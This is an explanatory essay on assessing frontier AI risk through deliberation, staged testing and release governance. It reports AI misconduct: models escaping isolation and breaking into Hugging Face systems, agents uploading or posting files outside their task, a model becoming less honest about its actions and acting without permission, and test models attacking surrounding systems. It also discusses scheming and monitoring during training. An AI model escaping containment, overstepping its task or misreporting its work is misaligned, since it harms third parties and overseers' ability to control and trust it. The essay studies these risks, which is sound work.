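Each score s is how well the site does on one criterion, and each weight w is how much the group cares about it. Specialists can measure many of the scores, but the weights are value judgements, and each group settled its own by discussion.

| Criterion | Company, first weights | Advisory group | Company, revised weights |
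|---|---|---|---|
| Wetlands disruption | 54 | 15 | 14 |
| Surface water quality | 11 | 15 | 19 |
| Protected air quality areas | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Sensitive terrestrial communities | 6 | 15 | 11 |
| Sensitive land uses | 6 | 15 | 11 |
| Proximity to urbanized areas | 6 | 0 | 11 |
| Existing sources of air pollution | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| County tax base | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| Proximity to disturbed areas | not used | 19 | 11 |

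The company's group had put more than half its weight on wetlands. The advisory group spread its weight more evenly and added a criterion, proximity to already disturbed land, because it feared that a remote plant would bring sprawl. After reading the advisers' reasons, the company's group adopted the new criterion and moved most of its weights towards the advisory group's.

A simplified example shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose site A spares the wetlands entirely but is on undisturbed land, so it scores 1 on wetlands and 0 on disturbed land. Site B scores 0.5 on wetlands and 1 on disturbed land, and the two sites tie on everything else. With the same measurements, A beats B by 54 to 27 under the company's first weights, but B beats A by 26.5 to 15 under the advisers' weights and by 18 to 14 under the company's revised weights.

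In the actual search, the advisers' weights selected 59 areas and the company's revised weights selected 57. The two lists shared 55 areas, so 61 different areas went forward. Later rounds cut these to 21, then to 6, and finally to one preferred site and two alternates. The work took more than 18 months. When the committee wrote, licensing was proceeding without opposition, and two advisers one might have expected to oppose the company had publicly supported the process.

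That is an encouraging result for a company-run exercise, but the advisers were helping to decide where to build the plant, not whether to build it. A developer could copy the method faithfully, invite outsiders to rank safeguards or groups of customers, and never raise the question of whether to release the model.

### Information and synthesis

People outside an analysis sometimes know facts that the analysts lack. The National Academies' *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process* describes what happened to sheep farmers in Cumbria, northern England, after the Chernobyl accident. Government scientists expected radioactive caesium to become locked in the soil, so officials assured the farmers that their lambs would be exposed for only a few weeks. The assumption apparently came from the clay soils of southern England. Cumbria's acidic, organic-rich soils left the caesium available to the grass,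 and the problem lasted much longer. Officials also advised the farmers to keep their lambs out of the valleys, which was impossible on unfenced land.

The farmers could have corrected the advice about the valleys in a single conversation, but correcting the error about the soil required both local knowledge and chemistry. The committee therefore said that deliberation at this step should help frame a study before it starts and help interpret the findings afterwards.

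In the synthesis, analysts contribute statistics, models and estimates of uncertainty. Discussion shows whether the people who have to use the result can understand it and whether it answers their questions. One procedure, which Ortwin Renn and colleagues developed and used in Western Europe, does not aim for an agreed summary. Technical experts meet, make individual estimates, discuss them and estimate again. They report their figures in writing, and those who disagree about how to interpret the data explain their views on video. A panel of citizens then watches the videos and questions experts until its members are satisfied.

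### An invented model, from start to finish

The committee's cases are all environmental, so this invented example shows how the same steps might go for an AI model. Suppose a developer has nearly finished training a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and hopes to release it in ten weeks.

The developer first learns of the ability from its own tests. Staff start with the familiar question of whether a criminal could use the model to break into a company. Then they talk to hospital IT managers and to volunteers who maintain free software that many businesses rely on. The volunteers worry less about criminals than about the number of flaws reported to them. They already receive more reports than they can fix, and a model that makes flaws easier to find will add to the backlog even if every user is honest. The developer now has two definitions of the problem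 and keeps both, as the water negotiators did.

To design the process, analysts list the kinds of software in which the model finds the most flaws and identify who depends on that software. They find that small hospitals and water utilities are heavily exposed, though none had asked to take part. The participants then discuss who will represent these organizations and who may see unpublished results.

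They also agree in advance how the review will end. Otherwise, opponents of the release could keep asking for one more test, and the developer could declare the discussion over when its launch date arrives. The National Academies suggested that participants agree beforehand on limits and voting rules, such as a majority vote or a "half veto", under which any two participants can block a decision. The Academies also warned that agencies organizing a review may call for more study to postpone a decision, but a company with a product to sell is more likely to want to stop early.

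The staff first list two options, release and delay. The volunteers suggest a third, giving maintainers the model a month before anyone else. Someone proposes fixing every known flaw before release, but the group drops the idea after the analysts estimate that it would take years. The outcomes to study now include how long flaws stay open and how many hours hospital systems are down, as well as the number of break-ins.

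In the main test, security testers using the model break into 30 of 100 systems. The hospital managers point out that all 100 run current software, while many of their own machines run versions that are years old. The testers build a second set of 100 systems with older software and break into 45. Specialists then disagree about how many of these break-ins would work against an organization that monitors its network, and another experiment could settle only part of the disagreement.

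The first draft of the synthesis rates the risk "moderate", which does little to help the board choose between options or the hospitals decide what to repair first. The next draft gives the expected effects of each option separately, describes the specialists' disagreement, and lists what nobody studied. While discussing it, a maintainer asks what would happen if someone leaked the model during the month of early access. Nobody has looked into that, so the analysts investigate. They may need to do more analysis if new evidence emerges after release.

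### Judgements that look technical

The invented assessment contains at least five value judgements, and people who assess real AI models have to make similar choices. Readers of the finished document could easily mistake these judgements for measurements, because they would see so many test results. The National Academies found value judgements throughout the risk analysis of its time, many of them in places that looked purely technical.

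The developer has to decide which harms to count and in what units. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths in American coal mines fell sharply per ton of coal but rose slightly per employee. A government that needs a given amount of coal might look at deaths per ton, while a union leader might look at deaths per employee. Similarly, if a model's harmful answers fall from 4 to 2 per million conversations while the number of conversations grows tenfold, the total number of harmful answers still rises fivefold.

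The same score can look alarming or trivial depending on the baseline. Suppose the testers in the example had broken into 10 of the 100 systems without AI, 24 with the developer's previous model, 27 with a rival's model and 30 with the new model. The new model triples the number they can break into without AI, but adds only three to the number they can break into with the rival's model, which customers can already use. Both comparisons are legitimate, but if every developer compares each release only with models already on the market, many small increases can add up to a large one that no assessment shows. OpenAI avoids this in its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry by using the tools of 2021 as the baseline.

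Testers also have to decide how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities. If a model succeeds at a task in 5 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is 5 percent for one attempt, about 40 percent for ten and about 92 percent for fifty. The right number of attempts depends on how patient an attacker the developer wants to guard against, which the developer can't settle by experiment.

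Then there is the question of which error is worse. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, M the cost of releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards, and F the cost of putting those safeguards on a harmless one. Assuming that the safeguards work, adding them has the lower expected cost whenever pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means whenever

p > F / (F + M)

If the two errors are equally bad, the developer should add safeguards once p passes 50 percent. If missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad, it should add them at about 5 percent. A developer that waits for convincing evidence of danger has in effect chosen a low value for M, perhaps without noticing. Engineers and public health officials often build a margin of safety into their advice, while others think analysts should give their best estimate and leave the margin to the decision-maker. The committee held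 that no scientific technique could show which approach is right.

Finally, someone has to put an ambiguous result into words. After Chernobyl, American analysts used a standard model to predict about 50,000 extra cancer deaths. The Soviet government used the same model and reported an increase of about a quarter of 1 percent among the people exposed. In a well-known experiment, 44 percent of subjects chose radiation over surgery for an imagined lung cancer when shown the odds of dying, but only 18 percent did when shown the same odds as chances of survival. The wording influenced physicians as much as everyone else. The main result of the novice biology trial described earlier can be accurately reported as either "no significant difference in completion" or "could not rule out a doubling", and a hurried executive might well act differently on each.

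The committee advised organizations to anticipate which judgements of this kind would be contentious and put those on the agenda, because debating every one would make assessment unmanageable. For some of these, a developer can do something simpler and report its scores against two baselines, or its success rates at one attempt and at fifty, so readers can see how much the results depend on the choice.

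### A panel of 272 experts

Specialists deliberating among themselves tend to defer to status and to the majority. The Delphi method tries to reduce this by keeping the exchange anonymous. Experts submit estimates with their reasons, read what the others wrote, and may then revise. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three such rounds with 272 AI experts in late 2025. The experts considered 24 risks. They rated severity only for the risks within their expertise, and spread their probabilities over five levels of harm for the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant harm such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

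The panel's mean estimate of the probability of a catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks if organizations and governments continued their existing practices. The highest estimates were 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities and 21.0 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. Under "pragmatic" mitigation, both fell to about 12 percent, and the estimate for competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states) fell from 16.6 to about 7 percent. Five risks stayed above 10 percent, and none fell below 5 percent.

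Saeri and colleagues describe these numbers as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The 95 percent confidence interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9 to 26.4 percent, but it reflects variation among the panellists and would be just as narrow if they all shared the same mistake. A few high answers can also raise the mean considerably. If nine experts say 1 percent and a tenth says 90 percent, the mean is 9.9 percent, although none of them gave an answer close to that.

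The definition of catastrophe adds to the difficulty because it covers events as different as a $100 billion loss and the deaths of a million people. Two experts who gave the same probability may have been picturing different events. The researchers also deliberately kept the mitigation scenario short, so panellists may have imagined different policies.

Readers also cannot combine the 18 figures into an overall risk. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent. If the catastrophes strongly tended to occur together, the overall chance could be little higher than the largest single figure, about 21 percent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated.

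The panel's experience with one item supports the 1996 committee's case for discussing the problem first. The researchers took their 24 risks, including harm to the welfare of AI systems, from an earlier classification. The severity scale had no category for this harm, so panellists were instructed to adapt the column for human and civil rights, which they found difficult. Several explained that their ratings reflected confusion about the question rather than a view of the risk. More rounds of estimates could not fix this, because the fault lay in the scale. The researchers left the item out of their main charts.

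Scores are also a poor record of a disagreement. The Delphi panellists wrote down their reasons, and Saeri and colleagues published a selection, but most readers will remember the percentages. A panel could instead make the arguments its main product, as Renn's experts partly did with their videos. It would record each claim about a model, the evidence for it, the objections and the replies. A developer's board that learned that half its advisers doubted a particular safeguard could order a test of it, whereas a board told only that they put a risk at 12 percent would have little idea what to do next. But a board with a risk threshold would still need someone to commit to an estimate.

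### Whether deliberation contaminates the findings

Many scientists would object that findings should not depend on who took part. If executives, campaigners and trade groups help shape an analysis, they may shape its conclusions too. The trade groups in California made roughly this complaint, and a company can pressure its own analysts more directly than any outsider could.

The National Research Council called it critically important to protect analysis from political and other pressures that might bias the findings or the way they are described. In its scheme, participants may influence which questions the analysts study, which assumptions they use where data are lacking, and how much to rely on the results, but they may not dictate the results. In the Florida search, for example, the advisers changed the weights but had no say over how much wetland a given site contained, and anyone who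 disliked the weights could have scored the sites again with different ones.

The separation is harder to maintain where data are lacking. If nobody knows how many criminals would use a model, whoever chooses the assumption partly determines the answer, and a group can settle on a comfortable assumption as easily as one analyst can. The committee's best response is that somebody makes these choices in any case, and a varied group is more likely to notice a bad one. This is persuasive for honest oversights, such as the one about Cumbria's soil, but less so when a powerful participant wants a particular answer and the others depend on that participant for information.

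Even then, analysts can partly protect the analysis in two ways. They can run the calculation under each disputed assumption and publish all the results, so that participants can argue about which is most plausible but can't suppress an unwelcome one. They can also commit to the main measure before collecting any data, as the researchers in the novice biology trial did. Participants should argue about that measure before the test, when nobody knows which choice will favour release.

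## Assessment in stages, and what reopens a finding

A developer can change how it trains a model if a test result arrives during training, but a week before launch it can do little more than postpone the launch or restrict access. People who want better timing often call for "staged" assessment, but they use the word for three different practices.

Life-cycle assessment means examining a model at several points, from the plan to train it to its use by customers. Reassessment means returning to an earlier finding because new evidence has arrived. Staged release means giving the model to a small group first and to larger groups later. A developer can do any one of these without the others. For example, it could test a model at five points and never revisit a result, or release it in four waves without studying what happened. Staged release limits the damage by itself, since fewer people have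 the model at first, but it improves the assessment only if someone examines the early users' experience and has the power to stop the next wave.

### Six points in a model's life

The safety frameworks that METR compared typically schedule tests during training, before deployment and after it. Dividing these stages further shows what assessors can learn at each point and what the developer can still do about it.

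| Point | What assessors can learn | What the developer can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast before training | Likely abilities, judging by earlier models and the planned computing power | Whether to train the model, on what data, and in how isolated a system |
| Checkpoints during training | Abilities and habits as they form, including some that later training may hide | The training tasks and rewards, and whether to continue |
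| Before internal deployment | How the model behaves when it has tools and long tasks | Which staff and systems it can reach, and who monitors it |
| Before external deployment | What the finished model can do without safeguards | The release date, the customers and the functions on offer |
| After safeguards are added | How often attackers get past the safeguards, and so the residual risk | The strength of the safeguards, or the decision to release |
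| After release | Real use and misuse, and what outsiders build around the model | Access through the developer's own service, but not copies of published weights |

Assessors test the finished model twice before release, once without safeguards and once with them, and *Mind the Mitigation Gap* explains why they need both results. Suppose two models tested with safeguards each give dangerous help in 1 percent of conversations, one because it knows little and the other because its filters work well. This test doesn't distinguish them, but if someone steals the weights and removes the filters, only the second model becomes dangerous.

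Assessors generally learn more about a model as development proceeds, but the developer can then change less. This weakens the rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* that a Critical model needs safeguards during development, because OpenAI may not discover that a model is Critical until it has trained the model under weaker controls. In that case, OpenAI could have applied the safeguards in time only if it had forecast that the model would become Critical.

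### The Hugging Face incident

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, whose main risk is to the consumer. An AI model can do harm well before release, because its developer runs it on networked computers and gives it tools.

That happened in July 2026, when, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards, and the incident was mainly due to a research model meant only for internal use. An assessment confined to finished models on their way to customers would have missed the incident,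 because the harm occurred during a test and OpenAI was not preparing the main model involved for release.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that OpenAI traced the behaviour to May, more than two months before the break-in, and concluded that alignment (getting a model to act as its developer intends) had failed as much as security had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's request but covered only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public therefore has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of the earlier weeks.

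The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* summarizes some older cases that OpenAI later disclosed. In October 2025 a model under test could not find the information it needed, so it uploaded a file to a public hosting service and then tried to cite that file as a source. In April 2026 an agent posted files on the internet to share them with the other agents in its group, which was supposed to use only local files. In both cases a model went outside its task when it got stuck, though neither case looks like a break-in.

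OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its commercial models at the time would have prevented the July incident. If so, the company had adequate protection but was not using it where the models did the damage. A finding that a model is safe with certain safeguards does not apply to the same model running without them in a laboratory.

### Apollo Research's case for examining the training run

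Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. He responded to the incident by saying that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm" (quoted in Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). He argued that a smart, misaligned model will already cause harm during training or internal tests.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), published on 5 July, just before the incident, gives a more detailed argument. It is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't want while hiding its intentions or abilities from them. A finished model can escape detection if it never misbehaves flagrantly under effective oversight and its reasoning is too obscure for anyone to work out how it would have acted in other circumstances. Apollo thinks a tendency to scheme may be visible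 partway through training and then disappear, either because the model absorbs it or because later training removes the outward signs.

It therefore calls for outside assessors to examine checkpoints (saved copies of a partly trained model), the data and reward signals used in training, and the record of the developer's decisions. The case for examining decisions is the least obvious. Suppose a developer sees alarming reasoning in a model's written thoughts and trains it on examples of nicer reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but after twenty rounds the developer may only have trained the model to write thoughts that don't alarm anyone. A test of the finished model would find clean reasoning either way, whereas a log of the twenty interventions would give an assessor reason to doubt it.

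The July incident supports only part of this argument. It shows that harm can occur before release, but the agents left signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. More inspection might have produced more signs that the company also neglected. An outside assessor could perhaps have made OpenAI respond, but so could an internal rule that required a response.

Apollo acknowledges other difficulties. Nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge in ordinary training, so nobody knows how to test for one correctly, even with perfect access. Scheming might also be undetectable throughout training. And if a bad behavior appears in one checkpoint but not the next, the developer may have corrected it, or the model may have learned to hide it. An assessor would need a way to tell which happened, and Apollo's proposal is partly a plan for developing one.

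Hobbhahn's claim is also too broad when it comes to misuse. A criminal can't use a model that only the developer's staff can reach, unless someone steals or leaks it, so not releasing a model remains an important barrier to most of the biological and criminal scenarios. His claim is much more convincing for harm that a model causes without a malicious user.

Testing earlier is also risky, since the July break-in happened during a test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier tests, tighter isolation and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to securely contain something much smarter than you. Apollo would also benefit if its recommendation were adopted, because it intends to carry out such assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give Apollo training data and records of interventions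 for a first attempt at one.

There is a good case for assessing models during training, mainly as an addition to testing before release. The case is stronger for the visible misbehaviour of the July agents, which assessors know how to recognize, than for the hidden misbehaviour that worries Apollo most.

### Astra, a finding that moved

OpenAI was assessing GPT-6 Astra in the same weeks as the Hugging Face incident, though Astra was not involved in it. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI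 paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level, after the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system during tests by experts. OpenAI also judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. The rollout began on 3 September, with the most advanced cyber functions going first to a small group of testers.

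The uncertain finding in August was enough to bring in stricter controls. Waiting for a firm finding would have left Astra under the old controls for another 25 days. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company has likewise treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Outsiders had much less time to react to the release decision, because OpenAI published its conclusion two days before the rollout and promised fuller evidence in the system card at launch.

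The evidence it did publish was encouraging but limited. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Other safeguards would have to catch the remaining 8.5 percent. OpenAI also built a trap from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the July incident, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. OpenAI had already released Sol, so for that model the test was a reassessment. Astra's result is harder to interpret, because a model that recognized the trap would also avoid attacking.

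The good results did not carry over to the next model, which shows that a small change in version number does not justify reusing the previous model's findings. In late September OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had become less honest with users about what it had done and more prone to press ahead with tasks without asking permission. By 18 November, OpenAI was citing the model in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) as one it had held back for safety reasons.

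### Reports on a calendar, and a case for each training run

Astra's findings changed when OpenAI had new results. Anthropic also reports at regular intervals, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026. Each report covers the company's models as a group, so it can include a safeguard that has weakened since launch or a risk that arises from several models combined. Anthropic has also issued a separate update on alignment risk from its Mythos model. According to Apollo Research, that update discusses monitoring of training.

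A fixed reporting schedule requires a company to report even when it has nothing to launch, but it can be too slow. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident emerged in May and led to a break-in by July. A company that had reported at the start of May would not have had to report again until August at the earliest.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes an earlier check, during training. It argues for requiring structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to safety-critical industries and treat them as arguments about deployment. A safety case for a training run must instead argue that the developer can acceptably continue training this model, in this environment, with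 this monitoring.

Such a case might argue that training does not reward dangerous shortcuts, that isolation will hold if the model takes one anyway, and that monitoring will stop the model if isolation fails. OpenAI's guidelines, as summarized in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, suggest evidence for each step. Staff would clean up the training tasks and penalize attempts to exploit the test environment. They would use checkpoints from the run to attack their own isolation systems. A live monitor would alert someone and automatically pause a run before it did harm.

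Such layers can be much more likely to fail together than their individual failure rates suggest. Suppose each of the three fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But if there is also a 2 percent chance that the model has become capable enough to defeat every layer at once, the total is about 2.1 percent, or 21 times as high. Improving one layer would barely change that figure. An assessor reading a safety case should therefore look for anything that could break several layers together, such as a sudden jump in the model's ability.

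OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the reasoning stays useful to monitors. A model rewarded for innocent-looking thoughts may learn to produce them whatever it does. Apollo has a similar worry about repeated corrections, but hiding the reasoning from graders does not prevent staff from reading it and adjusting the training in response.

OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before external release. The company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. These changes are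 substantial, but their strictness will depend on whether a review can stop a run that the company badly wants to continue.

### Whether a late assessment can still stop anything

Like the owners of the Ohio incinerator, an AI developer invests more at each stage, and critics can reasonably doubt that it will stop near the end. Even a developer that ignores money already spent has more to lose by stopping late. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and should bring in $1.2 billion. Abandoning it before training forfeits $200 million in expected profit. After the developer has spent $900 million, it needs only $100 million more to collect the $1.2 billion, so abandoning the model forfeits $1.1 billion. The expected harm to the company would then have to be five and a half times as large to justify stopping, even though the danger to everyone else is the same.

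*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025)* recommends reducing the burden of risk management by doing it before the final training run. Before it starts spending, a developer can also write down which results would make it stop. It can then give someone outside the product team the power to enforce that commitment.

A developer that stops late also doesn't have to abandon the model. If the developer in the example could repair it for an extra $100 million and still earn $1.1 billion, holding it back would cost only $200 million. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was somewhat similar, since the company hoped to train the same base model further. The decision is evidence that a developer will hold back a finished model, though OpenAI also had a commercial reason to do so because the model behaved poorly towards users.

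Checks during training also cost money. Apollo expects assessments that run alongside training not to delay releases. OpenAI, however, reported great cost and delay from strengthening its research systems, and estimated that monitoring a model adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run it. The two claims concern different activities, but if an assessment finds a problem and the developer takes it seriously, it will cause a delay.

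Another objection is that an assessment that can always be reopened never concludes. Frequent testing does produce false alarms. If each of 12 independent checks has a 3 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 31 percent. A developer that had to restart the whole assessment after every alarm would rarely finish, and its staff might learn to ignore the alarms.

Repeated testing can also favour release. Suppose a test detects a dangerous model 80 percent of the time, and the developer can retest until the model passes. If the errors are independent, a dangerous model has about a 67 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Developers should therefore report every attempt and explain what they changed between a failure and a pass. The change may have removed the danger or only its symptoms, so there is good reason to repeat the assessment with a test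 the developer did not use while making repairs.

An assessment can be closed without being permanent. OpenAI's governance framework calls for a written justification for accepting a model's risk, including the foreseeable conditions in which it would no longer hold. The finding then stands until one of those conditions occurs, and people who dislike it have to point to new evidence rather than just ask for another test.

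### What should reopen a finding

The events that should reopen a finding depend on what the finding assumed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests testing again when a model exceeds the previous best performance, its system changes significantly after release, or outside advances let users draw out new abilities. The July incident and GPT-6.1 Astra suggest several more triggers.

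| Event | What it puts in doubt | What to assess again |
|---|---|---|
| A model beats the previous best on general tests | The forecast of its abilities | Dangerous capabilities |
| The developer trains the model further, even for a minor update | Findings about behaviour as well as ability | Alignment, and any capability that may have changed |
| The model gets new tools, or outsiders find better ways to use it | Tests that assumed fewer tools or less skilled users | Capabilities under the new conditions |
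| Someone defeats a safeguard | The estimate of residual risk | The model with its repaired safeguards |
| The developer gives access to a wider group | Assumptions about who will use the model | Threat scenarios and monitoring |
| An agent escapes isolation or exceeds its task | The argument for continuing to run it | The safety case, before the run resumes |
| Someone finds an error in a test | Every finding that relied on the test | Those findings, including ones about older models |

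Few of these events require a complete reassessment. A new search tool might call for another capability test but leave the estimate of a pathogen's spread unchanged. An agent's escape is more serious, because it can undermine the containment that makes further testing safe.

OpenAI's existing rules cover part of the list. For models subject to the European Union's AI Act, OpenAI commits to updating its report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the basis for accepting the risk. Its examples are further training that changes a model's capabilities, riskier uses or integrations, and serious incidents. For its most capable models, it also considers every six months whether an update is due.

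The six-monthly check has some wide exceptions. OpenAI will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, even though its behaviour may have proved worse than expected. It also will not consider one necessary if a more capable model is less than a month away, even though customers might keep using the old one. The framework applies to released models and only in some cases to internal ones, so it may not have covered the research model at the centre of the July incident.

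The hardest trigger to define is a warning sign that has not yet caused harm. For individual alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. A similar default could apply to findings about a whole model. For example, one confirmed escape from a test environment could suspend the safety case for a run until someone outside the team has reviewed it. Smaller violations could do the same once they exceeded a number the developer set before training.

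## The decision-maker's part, and who sets the acceptable level of risk

The person who decides whether a suspended training run may resume or a finished model may go on sale often hopes for a particular answer. Risk specialists have argued for decades about how closely the decision-maker should be involved in the assessment.

### The case for distance and the case for involvement

The argument for keeping decision-makers out has three premises:

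1. The person who decides on a release usually has a stake in it.
2. Assessors who depend on that person may shade their findings to suit, perhaps without noticing.
3. Readers can't easily tell a shaded finding from an honest one.

If these hold, the assessors should finish their work before the decision-maker gets involved. The argument for bringing decision-makers in runs as follows:

1. Assessors can't study everything, so somebody has to choose the questions.
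2. The decision-maker knows which options are open and what information would change the choice.
3. An assessment that ignores those options can be scientifically sound and still be no help.

If these hold, the decision-maker should be involved before testing starts.

All six premises are plausible. The conclusions conflict only if helping to choose the questions also gives the decision-maker a say in the answers. The National Research Council would let participants influence the questions but not dictate the results. It rejected a rigid separation between assessing a risk and managing it, but found the distinction useful, partly to keep people from confusing the size of a risk with the cost of reducing it.

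The 1983 committee gave a practical reason for assessors and decision-makers to talk to each other: a first screening and a comparison of options may need different assumptions. A developer screening twenty checkpoints wants a test that is cheap to run and rarely misses a dangerous one, even if it raises false alarms. The same developer choosing between a general release and a limited one needs to know how much risk the limits remove. Assessors therefore need to know which decision their work will inform in order to choose the right method.

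The choice of question can determine the answer. For example, an executive who asks only for a comparison with rival models, and so sets the baseline, will probably get a reassuring answer. Developers can limit this problem by recording what executives asked for and when. Once the results are in, an executive can still fairly ask what the risk would be if the company sold only to vetted customers, which calls for more analysis. But an executive who asks whether the risk could be called "moderate" is pressing the assessors to change their finding.

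Assessors can overstep too. The Council compared a 30 percent lifetime risk of cancer for one person with a 15 percent risk for each of two people. The expected number of cancers is 0.3 in both cases. No analysis can show which situation is better, so an assessor who quietly picks one is making a choice that belongs to someone else.

### Who advises and who accepts the risk

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, decides whether to release a model and accepts whatever risk remains. Before that decision, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews a Capabilities Report, which contains the evaluation results, and a Safeguards Report, which describes the planned protections. The group judges the residual risk and recommends what to do. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision,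 and the board may reverse it.

The advisers have little power. OpenAI's leadership appoints them for one-year terms and also appoints the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Leadership can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". This makes responsibility clear, since the chief executive can't blame a committee for the decision. But an adviser who hopes for another term has a reason to agree with leadership. OpenAI partly offsets this by promising to document the group's reasoning and allowing employees to ask for a summary of its recommendations.

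Some of these jobs overlap. The Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and then judges results against thresholds based on them, so the same people help define danger and decide whether a model has reached it. The head of preparedness had an even broader role. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the advertised duties included running capability evaluations, setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needed restrictions, so one person would have both measured the risk and set the limit. OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of news coverage. The change may have split these duties between groups or moved them together to another group.

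Formally, the Safety and Security Committee is better placed to refuse. It belongs to the nonprofit that appoints the company's directors. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, says that agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware let the committee halt a release. The agreements also require directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for information had delayed other models, and that nobody had objected.

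So the committee's role is more than a formality. But Kolter is the only director of the nonprofit who doesn't also sit on the company's board, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Part-time directors without staff depend heavily on what executives choose to tell them. The public doesn't know whether the committee heard about the earlier escapes from OpenAI's test environments before the Hugging Face break-in.

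Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the final decision jointly to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. If they decided to proceed, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. The officer both oversaw the policy's implementation and helped decide whether a model had satisfied it. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, internal councils such as the company's AGI Safety Council would review and approve the response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. A council brings in more views than one executive, but outsiders may find it harder to tell who accepted the risk.

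### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

All these bodies need a standard for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare the capability thresholds that developers use with the risk thresholds common in other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

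A risk threshold is only as good as the risk estimate a developer compares with it, and developers can measure a model's capabilities more reliably than they can estimate its risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company would first set a limit on risk, then map the ways a model could lead to harm, and then work out which capabilities would push the risk past the limit. Those capabilities would become the thresholds that guide day-to-day decisions.

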